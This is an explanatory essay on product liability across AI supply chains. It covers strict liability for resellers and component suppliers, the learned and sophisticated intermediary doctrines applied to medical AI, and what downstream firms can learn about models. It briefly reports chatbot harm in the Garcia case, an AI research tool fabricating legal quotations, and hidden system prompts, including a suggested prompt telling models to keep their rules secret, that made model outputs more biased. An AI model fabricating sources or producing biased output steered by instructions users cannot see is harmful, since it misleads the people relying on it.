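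The regulator based its reasoning on what Amazon does, listing pricing, payment, packaging, delivery, customer service, returns and recalls in a passage that Consumer Reports quotes. Arnold & Porter's *Amazon Is a CPSA Distributor of Products* (2024) describes an earlier order by an administrative judge, which told Amazon to stop the sales, notify buyers, require proof that they had destroyed the product before refunding them, and report every month. The regulator issued its final order on notices and refunds in January 2025.

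Amazon sued, arguing that such orders cannot apply to a company that only provides logistics for others (Amazon, 2025). The two sides began discussing a settlement in December 2025 (Product Safety Letter, *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April*, 2026). On 24 November 2026, however, a federal court in Maryland ruled for the regulator and dismissed Amazon's complaint. Amazon told Dow Jones that it had already carried out many of the ordered remedies and was reviewing its options (Morningstar, *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders*, 2026).

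A recall duty requires less judgement from an intermediary than vetting does. Someone else has already found the hazard, and Amazon has to stop the sales and reach the buyers, which it can do well because it has their addresses. It does not have to predict which carbon monoxide detectors will fail to sound. The order also does not compensate anyone for injuries. For AI, the comparable duty would fall on a host or reseller after someone had shown that a particular model version was dangerous. The intermediary would need customer records and a way to cut off access, but little expertise in testing models.

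### Did liable sellers check more?

Traynor cited no evidence that liable retailers make products safer, and the Amazon rulings offer little. Economists have studied the effects of product liability in general. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), reviewed research on private aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines and found little sign that lawsuits had made these products safer. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), compared US states between 1981 and 2000 and found that most legal reforms restricting lawsuits, including product liability reforms, were associated with fewer accidental deaths outside traffic. One explanation they offer is that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them.

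These results are a poor guide to what shops do, because neither work measures whether retailers tested more products or dropped more suppliers. States that reform their courts also differ from other states in many ways, which makes the link with deaths hard to interpret. A better study would track retailers' testing budgets, or injuries from the goods they sell, before and after each state adopted an innocent-seller law. Without such a study, the claim that liability makes sellers check is plausible but weakly supported.

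Amazon's conduct fits the view that liability leads sellers to insure against defects at least as well as the view that it leads them to check for defects. In August 2021, four months after *Loomis*, Amazon announced that it would pay claims of under $1,000 for injury or property damage from vendors' defective products, at no cost to the vendor. It said such claims made up more than 80% of all cases. It also required its larger vendors to carry liability insurance. Consumer Reports credits Amazon with several positive steps on product safety in recent years, but the company faced pressure from lawsuits, press coverage and the regulator in that period, so nobody can say which of them produced those steps.

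### Is a model a product?

Strict liability applies to an AI reseller only if it sells a product rather than a service. A patient who gets bad advice from a doctor, for example, has to prove negligence. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them much as they do tangible property.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss product liability claims over an AI chatbot app, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots that play fictional characters on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders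 and Google. The company sought dismissal of the product claims, arguing among other things that software is not a tangible good.

She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app itself, not the ideas or expressions in it, such as what its chatbots wrote. That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to an AI medical scribe, which buyers want for the text it produces. A patient whose letter names the wrong knee would do better to argue that the scribe should have flagged doubtful passages than to base the claim on the wrong word itself.

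The order decided only that the case could go on. At that stage a judge takes the claimant's allegations as true, and no jury ever tested them. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle, and the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The agreement also covered several other families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

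Developers still dispute that chatbots are products. In October 2026, OpenAI asked another federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

A legislature could settle this by statute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5044* (2026) summarises a proposed Chatbot Provider Liability Act that would deem chatbots products for strict liability purposes. An injured user could recover damages, lawyers' fees and costs, and seek a court order against the provider. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that paying the winner's legal fees would make many more small claims worth bringing. The bill went back to the House Rules Committee in March 2026, usually a sign that a bill has stalled,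 but legislators still heard testimony on it in May. EPIC (2026), a privacy and consumer-rights group, told them that the bill would bring justice to people severely harmed by chatbots. NetChoice (2026), an association of technology companies, replied that the bill's core error was treating AI systems as products, and that the state's fraud and negligence laws were enough.

Classifying chatbots as products might change less for resellers than either side suggests. If Illinois did so, a firm that merely resold a chatbot could presumably use section 2-621 like any other seller. It would name the developer, and if the developer was a large company with offices in the United States, the reseller would be out of the strict liability claim within months. Resellers would then remain exposed to strict liability mainly when the developer was insolvent, foreign or impossible to identify.

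### Suppliers of parts

A language model inside another firm's app looks like a component, such as a tyre on a car. American law has a special rule for components, and *Garcia* is an early attempt to apply it to AI. Under this rule, the maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. Even if the part was sound, its maker is also liable if it played a substantial role in building the part into the finished product, and the combination was defective and caused the harm.

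Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the model behind Character.AI at Google, before the two founders left to start their own company. The judge did not think it enough that the app used technology similar to something Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and had supplied the specialised chips and cloud services without which the app could not exist. If true, that amounted to a substantial role. The judge contrasted it with an earlier case in which designing car seats jointly with the car maker was not enough on its own. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports a Google spokesperson's denial that the company had made or run the app or supplied any part of it.

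The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted a wrong. This claim requires actual knowledge, so ignoring warning signs is not enough. It also requires substantial assistance, which does not include routine services offered to everyone. Garcia has met both requirements for now by pointing to Google's internal research on the dangers of such chatbots and to computing services that Google had tailored to one customer. An ordinary cloud host that sells the same access to everybody and has done no such research would be much harder to sue on this ground.

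App stores hardly figure in this reasoning. People downloaded Character.AI more than 10 million times from Apple's and Google's stores, but Garcia did not sue Apple, and the judge's discussion of Google's liability focused on the technology and computing it had allegedly supplied to help build the app.

The second branch of the component rule may discourage model developers from helping their customers with safety. A developer that sends engineers to help an integrator build safer filters takes a larger part in the finished product and so may increase its own exposure to liability, while one that sells access on standard terms and never learns what the customer is building avoids that added exposure. Courts can reduce this problem by refusing to treat ordinary safety advice as a substantial role, and the car seat case lends some support to that approach. Staying uninvolved does not protect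 a developer if the model itself is defective.

### Traynor's reasons and a reseller of model access

Suppose a vendor of patient-record software sells an AI scribe that a small company built on a leading developer's model. The scribe puts the wrong drug in a patient's notes, and she is hurt.

The records supplier may well be the firm the patient can most easily reach. The developer has far more money, but it supplied a component, so she would have to show that the model itself was defective or that the developer had helped to build the scribe. The small company that made the finished product may have little insurance. Traynor's first reason can therefore hold in the middle of a chain even when there is a rich developer at the top. It fails when the reseller sells only direct access to the developer's own chatbot, because the patient can then sue the developer as the maker of the whole product.

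His point about sharing costs holds only if the manufacturer depends on the seller, as well as having a continuing business relationship with it. Ford depended on dealers to finish and sell its cars, but a leading AI developer hardly needs a small reseller and can refuse to indemnify it. An insured reseller could still pay the victim, but the developer whose design caused the injury would then bear little of the cost.

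The safety reason is the weakest of the three here. The same lack of bargaining power limits how hard a small reseller can press the developer, although it may have real influence over a small scribe company that depends on it for customers. The reseller also does nothing like the dealer's final adjustments. Maywood Bell had the car in its workshop and could reach the brakes, whereas a reseller that passes on login details never has the model at all. But it has a help desk, where doctors may report strange notes weeks before anyone is hurt. Vandermark said that he had reported his car's first swerve to an attendant who could have looked at the brakes. The reseller's help desk staff can only forward a complaint to the scribe's maker, and they need to recognise that it is worth forwarding.

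## When may a maker rely on an expert intermediary to handle the risk?

Some intermediaries, unlike a reseller's help desk, know far more than the manufacturer does about the person at risk. American law lets a manufacturer rely on them only to warn people about a product's dangers. Doctors are the usual example. Under the *learned intermediary doctrine*, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device warns the doctor and relies on the doctor to warn the patient.

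Justice Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, explained how this works in California:

1. The maker must warn doctors of any risk that is more than negligible, unless the medical profession already knows about it.
2. An adequate warning to the doctor fulfils the maker's duty to warn. The patient cannot sue the maker for not telling her directly.
3. The doctor considers the warning together with the patient's own needs and risk factors, recommends a treatment, and gives her the information she needs to decide.
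4. If the doctor fails to pass the warning on, the patient has a claim against the doctor and not against the maker.
5. If the maker's warning to the doctor was inadequate, the patient can sue the maker, but she has to prove that the poor warning caused her injury.

The doctrine changes whom the maker has to warn. Groban writes that it creates no immunity, and the patient can still sue if that warning was inadequate. *AI in Radiology* (2024) overstates the doctrine by describing it as preventing patients from suing device makers directly.

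### The case that gave the doctrine its name

The phrase comes from a case that the maker, Sterling Drug, lost. Maxine Cornish took Sterling's Aralen, a drug used for arthritis, every day for about four years. Its active ingredient, chloroquine, destroys cells in the retina in a small percentage of patients, and it permanently damaged her sight. A British medical journal first described the condition in October 1959. In 1960 Sterling added the risk to a product card its sales representatives gave doctors, but the jury heard evidence that doctors did not regularly consult these cards. Sterling did not write to all doctors until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug.

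A federal appeals court upheld an $80,000 award against Sterling Drug in an opinion, usually dated 1966, that is reprinted in Go Syfert's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish*. Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would have. The judges replied that a patient's doctor is "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". A shopper who doesn't know she has an allergy can't use a warning about it, but a doctor who knows the symptoms can watch for them, especially when the damage develops slowly.

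Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court held that this was irrelevant because the only issue was whether Sterling had made reasonable efforts to warn them. An AI developer that mentions a newly discovered fault only in its release notes might face the same problem if doctors seldom read them.

Courts have since given several reasons for the doctrine, and three matter most for AI. The doctor has the expertise to weigh the risk, has a direct relationship with the patient, and makes a separate decision about each patient. Courts have also relied on the practical point that drug makers had no good way to reach patients.

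### Advertising, and a state that refused

Drug makers later began reaching patients directly through television. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the learned intermediary doctrine did not apply where the maker had advertised directly to consumers. No other state followed until 2007, according to the Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule*.

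West Virginia then went further, refusing to adopt the doctrine at all in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007). Nancy Gellner had died suddenly on the third day after she began taking Propulsid. Her doctor had prescribed it and given her free samples from the maker's representatives. The maker planned to show that the doctor should never have prescribed it to her, and the doctor planned to show that the maker's warnings were inadequate. Chief Justice Davis called the reasons for the doctrine largely outdated. Much of Davis's reasoning rested on advertising aimed at patients, on which drug makers spent $12 million in 1989 and $2.38 billion in 2001. The Federalist Society objects that no such advertising was at issue in the case.

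Justice Maynard (2007), who agreed with the result, imagined a patient suing both a small-town doctor and a drug company. Under the doctrine, the company would drop out and leave the doctor to face the lawsuit alone. A hospital sued alongside an AI developer might raise much the same objection.

West Virginia's refusal lasted nine years, until the legislature adopted the learned intermediary doctrine by statute in *SB 15* (2016). The defence lawyer Bexis notes that the state's highest court recognised the change in 2018. Davis had counted only 22 states whose legislature or highest court had expressly adopted the doctrine, while other courts had claimed up to 48 by including lower-court rulings and federal predictions. The Drug and Device Law Blog quotes the Washington Supreme Court as writing in 2022 that every state had adopted it "in some iteration". The plaintiff in that case had suffered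 a stroke and sued the drug maker Eli Lilly. Hollingsworth LLP's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled for the company in March 2026 because he could not prove causation under the doctrine.

Causation was also the issue in *Himes*. After at least nine drugs had failed to help her, Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, in which a doctor passes a brief electric current through the head to treat severe depression. She alleges that the therapy caused brain damage and permanent memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, never warned her doctor of either risk. Her doctor said he would have recommended the treatment even if he had been warned, so a federal trial judge ruled for Somatics.

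Groban's court held that Himes can still win, even with this evidence, if she shows that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite the doctor's advice. The federal appeals court set aside the ruling for Somatics and told the trial judge to reconsider the case, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy.

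The ruling helps only patients who had a choice to make. A patient who hears that an AI scribe sometimes omits allergies could ask the doctor to take notes by hand, but one who never learns that software read her scan can't refuse it. Somatics also claimed that the doctor had read none of the material it sent him. The court didn't decide whether that would excuse the company, and the same dispute could easily arise over an AI developer's documentation.

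### When the intermediary is a business

Suppliers who sell to knowledgeable firms can use a wider rule, the *sophisticated intermediary doctrine*. The Supreme Court of California adopted it in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). William Webb handled asbestos cement pipe at work between 1969 and 1979 and later developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. One of the companies he sued, Special Electric, had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, which made the pipe. Special Electric earned a commission and never took possession of the asbestos, so its role was much like that of a reseller of AI licences.

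Under the rule in *Webb*, a supplier is not liable for failing to warn the final user if it proves two things:

- It adequately warned its buyer, or it knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
- It actually relied on the buyer to warn people further down the chain, and this was reasonable.

Whether the supplier's reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned users itself. The buyer's reputation, legal duties and incentives all matter. For example, a manufacturer that buys a dangerous ingredient may keep quiet about the danger to protect its own sales.

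The defence succeeded in an earlier case over ski bindings. The manufacturer knew that its bindings could fail to release with certain untreated plastic boots. It told a rental shop how to recognise and treat those boots, but did not warn individual skiers. The manufacturer was entitled to rely on the shop because the shop could inspect each pair of boots and was liable to its customers.

The court upheld a jury verdict against Special Electric, although its intermediary, Johns-Manville, seemed even better qualified. An expert witness knew of no American company that understood asbestos better, and Johns-Manville had its own research department and one of the world's largest asbestos mines. But the mine produced a different kind of asbestos from crocidolite, and nobody proved that Johns-Manville knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was. At least one salesperson had told customers that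 crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. The jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and the rest on others.

Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye thought the rule too generous to suppliers. She would have required a supplier either to warn its buyer or to know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger. If "should have been aware" is enough, each firm can assume that the next one knows, and no one gives a warning. Adding a warning to a sales contract costs almost nothing. Her objection is even stronger for AI, because a developer can email every firm with an account.

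### Why the business rule fits integrators better

Medical schools, licensing boards and malpractice law give a drug maker some reason to trust doctors it has never met. Nobody licenses AI integrators, and their expertise may range from that of former researchers at a leading laboratory to little more than skill at sales. The medical rule would treat all integrators alike, whereas *Webb* requires evidence about the particular buyer. The *Webb* rule also doesn't depend on anyone making a separate decision about each person affected, so it suits a product that serves thousands of people automatically.

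The burden of proof also differs. In California, the learned intermediary doctrine defines whom a drug maker has to warn, and the patient must prove that the maker failed to give that warning. The sophisticated intermediary doctrine is a defence, so the supplier has to prove it. A developer that wanted to use this defence would need records of what it told the integrator and why it expected the integrator to act on the warning, which would give it a reason to ask about the integrator's practices before selling. *Webb* suggests that a supplier of very dangerous products may have to make such inquiries.

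Developers might prefer the related *bulk supplier* rule, which California courts have used to excuse a company that supplied silicone for breast implants. The rule removes the duty to warn users of the finished product if the material isn't inherently dangerous, the buyer is sophisticated, manufacturing substantially changes the material, and the supplier has a limited role in making the product. A general-purpose model resembles a raw material in one respect, since its developer can't follow every use customers find for it. But an integrator that only writes a system prompt doesn't change the weights, so it would be hard to argue that it has substantially changed the model.

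### A radiologist, a bank's chatbot and a reseller

A radiologist might use an AI tool to mark suspicious areas on scans, then confirm or reject each mark. Most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026). The radiologist makes an individual decision but has a limited relationship with the patient, because radiologists often report to another doctor. That doctor can pass on the important information.

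The case for relying on an expert intermediary assumes that the expert can recognise the product's errors, and that premise fails for AI systems. A radiologist knows what tumours look like, but not necessarily which patients or scanners the software handles badly. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) considers it very unlikely that clinicians will catch most of an AI system's errors in daily practice, particularly if they have been told that it outperforms them. A developer can partly fix this by publishing error rates for different groups of patients, and the radiologist can at least look at the scan. Text is harder to check. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that when a language model invents a fluent chain of evidence, a clinician under realistic working conditions is less able than the developer to detect the failure.

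Experts who can check an AI tool's output don't always do so. In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a poor defendant's appeal and denied the lawyer his fee. He had admitted that CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's AI research tool, fabricated quotations and misrepresented court rulings. Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) point out in *When the Tool Breaks* that nobody named Thomson Reuters in any proceeding. The defendant lost a lawyer midway through the appeal, even though that lawyer satisfied all three premises better than a radiologist does. The lawyer could look up every quotation, he represented the person at risk, and he was working on that person's case alone.

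The medical rule does not fit an integrator that builds a bank's chatbot on a leading developer's model. The integrator may understand language models very well, though it probably knows less about mortgages, and it has no direct relationship with the bank's customers. Nobody makes an individual decision about those customers either, since the chatbot answers thousands of them without anyone reading the replies first.

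Under the business rule, the developer has a decent argument that it could rely on the integrator to warn the bank's customers. The developer doesn't know who they are, while the integrator can put a notice in the chat window. But the developer should have told the integrator about the specific danger. Everyone who builds chatbots knows that language models invent facts, just as Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was harmful, but they may not know that the latest version misstates early repayment charges in long conversations. The bank may also dislike a notice saying that its chatbot is unreliable on fees, so the developer has less reason to assume that customers will see one. Most of the harm would be financial, and strict product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so a customer would probably have to sue under some other law.

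A reseller of licences meets none of the three premises. It has no special knowledge of the model, it deals with a purchasing department rather than the people affected, and it makes no decisions about those people. It can still deliver a warning, and the business rule may require no more than that if the developer's warning is adequate. The developer could reasonably rely on the reseller to send a safety notice to a hospital, but not to work out what the notice means for the hospital's patients.

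Like Special Electric, a reseller that wants to use this defence would have to show that it reasonably relied on the hospital to tell the people at risk. It would also have to show that it either passed the warnings on or knew that the hospital was aware of the danger or should have been. The defence could fail if a salesperson played down the problem.

### Opaque tools and unexplained drugs

Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to medical AI, and Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) called the case law sparse. Scholars mostly doubt that the medical doctrine will transfer well. *Beyond Automation* (2026) finds it a useful analogy, but a weaker one when an individual clinician can't realistically reconstruct or verify what a system did. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, fears that injured patients will go without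 compensation because judges will put too much trust in doctors' expertise and in reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which she thinks lacks expertise in AI.

One reply is that doctors have always used treatments they can't explain. Nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Doctors rely on trials, which show how often a treatment helps or harms. In Cornish's case nobody could predict which patients would lose their sight, but the judges still thought a properly warned doctor had an excellent chance of preventing the injury.

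This answers the complaint about opacity fairly well. If a developer has tested an image-reading tool on thousands of scans with known outcomes, a radiologist can use those results without knowing why the tool marked a particular spot. But the results apply to the version the developer tested, and a developer may update a model several times a year, whereas a drug keeps the same molecule for decades. A drug trial also covers stated conditions and doses, while doctors can type almost anything into a language model.

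Another difference is that the injury in Cornish's case had symptoms a doctor could look for, while a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy looks exactly like the summary of a patient with no allergies. A doctor can handle the risk of a tool whose reasoning is unexplained if there is good evidence about the current version and its errors are noticeable. An explanation would help mainly by making more errors noticeable.

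### AI that advises patients directly

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish AI that assists clinicians from AI that advises patients directly. A tool inside a patient-records system might flag a dangerous combination of drugs to the doctor, who then decides what to do. The learned intermediary doctrine may protect that tool's developer from claims that it failed to warn the patient. When a patient asks a chatbot, no clinician stands between them, so the reason for protecting the developer no longer applies. Courts have consistently held that a manufacturer must warn the patient directly when there is no learned intermediary. It remains unsettled which kinds of claim patients can bring against the developers of such chatbots.

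Many people already use AI this way. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey in which 21.5% of 2,406 American adults had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of its answers. In a 2026 poll, about one in three adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year.

Etkin and Joralemon think this may create a new duty for doctors under ordinary malpractice law. Doctors already have to ask what medicines and supplements a patient takes. They don't routinely ask whether the patient has stopped a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice, but a careful doctor may soon have to. In a survey of nearly 1,700 American doctors, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI, although 30% believed most patients used it. The doctor would then be checking a product that neither the doctor nor the hospital chose, and could do little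 except correct its advice.

In January 2026, Utah announced a partnership with Doctronic, whose AI system is to prescribe almost 200 drugs without a physician, starting mainly with renewals, according to *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026). Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) suggests that the learned intermediary doctrine could extend to AI acting on its own, since drug makers rely on doctors because doctors know more about medicines than patients do. But the doctrine also assumes that the patient has a doctor to sue when a warning is not passed on. If software takes the doctor's place, someone else has to accept that responsibility, and the software's developer is the obvious candidate.

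### Claims about design

Both doctrines cover only warnings. The West Virginia Legislature's *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings* limits its protection to claims "based upon inadequate warning or instruction". In Webb's case, the jury considered the design claim separately and rejected it, and the court's ruling on intermediaries dealt only with the failure to warn. A developer that has told every doctor about a fault can therefore still be sued on the ground that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the fault.

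Claims about AI health tools are likely to take this form. Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who writes for the defence side, expects claimants to use a study in *Nature Medicine* in which one such tool recommended routine care for some simulated emergencies. They could argue that the tool's way of sorting urgent cases from routine ones is a design defect. A notice that the tool is not for diagnosis may not help much if the tool invites people to upload their medical records and ask about their symptoms. Claimants in chatbot lawsuits also point out that companies already use software to detect and block copyright-infringing output, and ask why the companies did not use similar software to protect users.

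Suppose the developer of an AI scribe warns every hospital in writing that the scribe sometimes leaves out drug allergies. A patient who has a severe reaction could not easily claim that her doctor was never warned. But she could still argue that the scribe should have compared its summary with the allergy list already in her records.

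## What can a downstream firm see of a model it did not build?

An auditor can examine a client's books, but a hospital that buys an AI scribe usually has no right to inspect the language model inside it. The firm that built the scribe may not have that right either. What a downstream firm can see depends largely on the form in which it receives the model.

Many integrators have only API access, or *black-box* access. Some hosts offer a little more, such as the probability the model gave each word, or the ability to fine-tune the model without receiving a copy of the result. A firm that downloads an open-weight model can examine its internal calculations, run it as often as the firm can afford, and keep an unchanged copy for years. The table shows what four kinds of firm can usually inspect, though a contract can expand or restrict any firm's access.

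| | Reseller | API integrator | Open-weights integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Published summary at most | Published summary, plus its own fine-tuning data | Published summary, plus its own fine-tuning data | Published summary at most |
| Weights | No | No | Yes | No |
| Developer's test results | Published ones | Published ones, sometimes more under contract | Published ones | Published ones, plus what its supplier passes on |
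| Instructions added by others | No | No | Few to find if it runs the model itself | No |
| Version changes | Notices from its supplier | Developer's change log | Makes them itself | Often only a change in behaviour |
| Usage logs | Accounts and billing | Requests made through its product | All of them if it runs the model, perhaps none if customers do | Its own staff's use |
| Harm to end users | Help-desk complaints | Reports from customers | Reports from customers | Sees much of it directly |

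The open-weights integrator has the best view of the model itself, but the weights reveal little about where the model came from. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had published their main models' weights and the amount of training data, but not which languages or subjects the data covered. Nobody can search billions of weights for the ones that make a medical scribe omit an allergy, so the integrator still has to test the model.

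If the integrator fine-tunes the model, the developer's test results become a weaker guide to how it behaves. Hopkins and colleagues showed that a base model trained to meet a fairness standard can stop meeting it after fine-tuning. The results of a safety test on the original model may likewise no longer hold.

A deployer can see almost nothing of what is in the table's upper rows, but it can see more of what is in the last row than anyone else. The hospital knows that its scribe runs in a noisy emergency department, that many of its patients speak Polish at home, and that doctors on night shifts approve notes without reading them. But as Reed and colleagues point out, it may not know about weaknesses that firms further up the chain have already found.

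Developers that sell mainly to businesses can know just as little about what happens downstream. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, had the two highest scores in the index, and both disclosed that they lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. Developers with popular chatbots of their own see more. Anthropic, for example, has published findings from one million consumer conversations. But conversation logs don't record what happens after the user closes the window, such as a patient's bad reaction to a drug.

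### The accountability horizon

A firm usually knows its own suppliers and customers, and may know who those firms deal with, but it can see very little beyond that. Researchers who study AI supply chains call this limit the *accountability horizon*. A hospital that bought its AI scribe through its records supplier probably knows who made the scribe. It may not know which language model the scribe uses, which host runs that model, or whether another company handles the speech recognition. The model's developer knows the integrator as a customer and may never have heard of the hospital. Public records don't fill the gap, since even the map of the industry by Cen and colleagues leaves out private deals.

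Hopkins and colleagues describe a danger that a downstream firm cannot see. Suppose an integrator gets a base model from one firm and fine-tuning data from another, without knowing that both firms drew on the same source. The product may be overconfident about the shared material, and the integrator has no reason to check for this. The model and the data might each seem harmless when inspected separately.

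Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the organisation that uses a system. A supplier may know of the risk but keep it to itself, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several firms' technologies interact, and appear only once the system is in use. A duty to disclose would help with the first problem but not much with the others.

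A model's developer may write one system prompt, the integrator may add a second and another firm a third. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, point out that each firm sees only the instructions it wrote, and that the person using the product usually sees none of them. Asking the model to reveal them is unreliable. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, suggested that its customers use a system prompt telling the model to refuse such questions because its rules are "confidential and permanent".

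These hidden instructions can change results. Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models with 50 descriptions of people, covering traits such as religion, political opinion and disability, and put each description in either the system prompt or the user's message. In one experiment the models described a group of people, and in another they ranked groups for a share of a resource in 40 scenarios. All six models produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. Putting it there could also move the rankings further from those the models gave without any such information.

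Those models are now old, and newer ones may handle the same information better. An integrator still has a problem, because it tests its scribe on top of a developer's prompt that it has never read and that the developer can rewrite. A few developers publish their prompts. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM earned full marks in the part of the transparency index that covers the default system prompt, though a company can meet that requirement by publishing the prompt for just one of the channels through which it offers the model.

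### What developers publish

Developers can tell downstream firms much about a model without giving them access to its weights. When they release a new model, many developers also publish a *system card* or *model card*, which describes what the model can do, which risks they tested for and what safeguards they added. Any integrator or hospital can read it for free.

Wan and colleagues measured how much of this information companies disclose. They scored each company's main model as of May 2025 on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop may be due to changes in the scoring, because 55 indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and several became stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously made public. For example, AI21 Labs reported in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training,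 but did not do so in 2025.

The results are better for downstream firms than the average suggests. Developers scored highest, at 75%, on safeguards and guidance for the firms that build on their models. They averaged 69% on release information such as terms of use and change logs. They scored much lower on model risks (32%) and the make-up of training data (15%).

| Information a downstream firm might want | Developers that disclosed it, out of 13 |
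|---|---|
| Change log | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| List of the risks considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The last row matters because a model trained on the test questions may be repeating memorized answers. An integrator that chooses between two models by their published scores can't rule this out.

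How much a downstream firm can learn about a model depends heavily on the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both published risk-test results and evidence about their safeguards, so a firm that builds on their models learns much more than one that builds on a model from xAI or Midjourney, which each scored 14 out of 100. OpenAI has also published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card about sensitive conversations, a subject the index doesn't cover. A hospital can use these documents to find out whether a developer looked for a particular danger, and can reject a model whose developer did not.

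System cards are less helpful for judging a particular product, because a developer that has never heard of the scribe won't have tested whether its model keeps drug allergies in a summary. Comparing models is also difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI tests, and that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

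Pressure from customers may improve disclosure. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that also serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds on a model takes on its risks, and so asks for more assurance. That is plausible, but four companies are weak evidence, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

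### A questionnaire for vendors

A buyer that wants more information than the published documents give can ask its vendor. In 2023 American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which wrote a standard vendor questionnaire called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover what a system is for, what data went into it, how well it performs and how the vendor manages the risks. More than 300 public bodies have used the form.

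Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, collected 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much relevant information they contained. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked in government.

Vendors disclosed the most about intended use, and 16 of the 39 sheets earned the top score there. Twenty-two sheets earned the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed. Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number but not the data behind it, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the results came from a public test dataset,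 so a city could not use them to compare two products.

The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors worried that competitors could obtain their answers through freedom of information requests. One said "everything's FOIAed". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Many could not have answered fully even if they had wanted to, because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4, whose developer had not told them what was in the training data.

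The form also served as an advertisement. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed sheets, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its own. Another vendor, asked about performance, reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure is useful to a busy department, but it doesn't show whether the reports are correct. Some buyers wanted no more information than this. A city finance specialist told the interviewers that how the AI worked didn't matter to them, only how it solved the problem.

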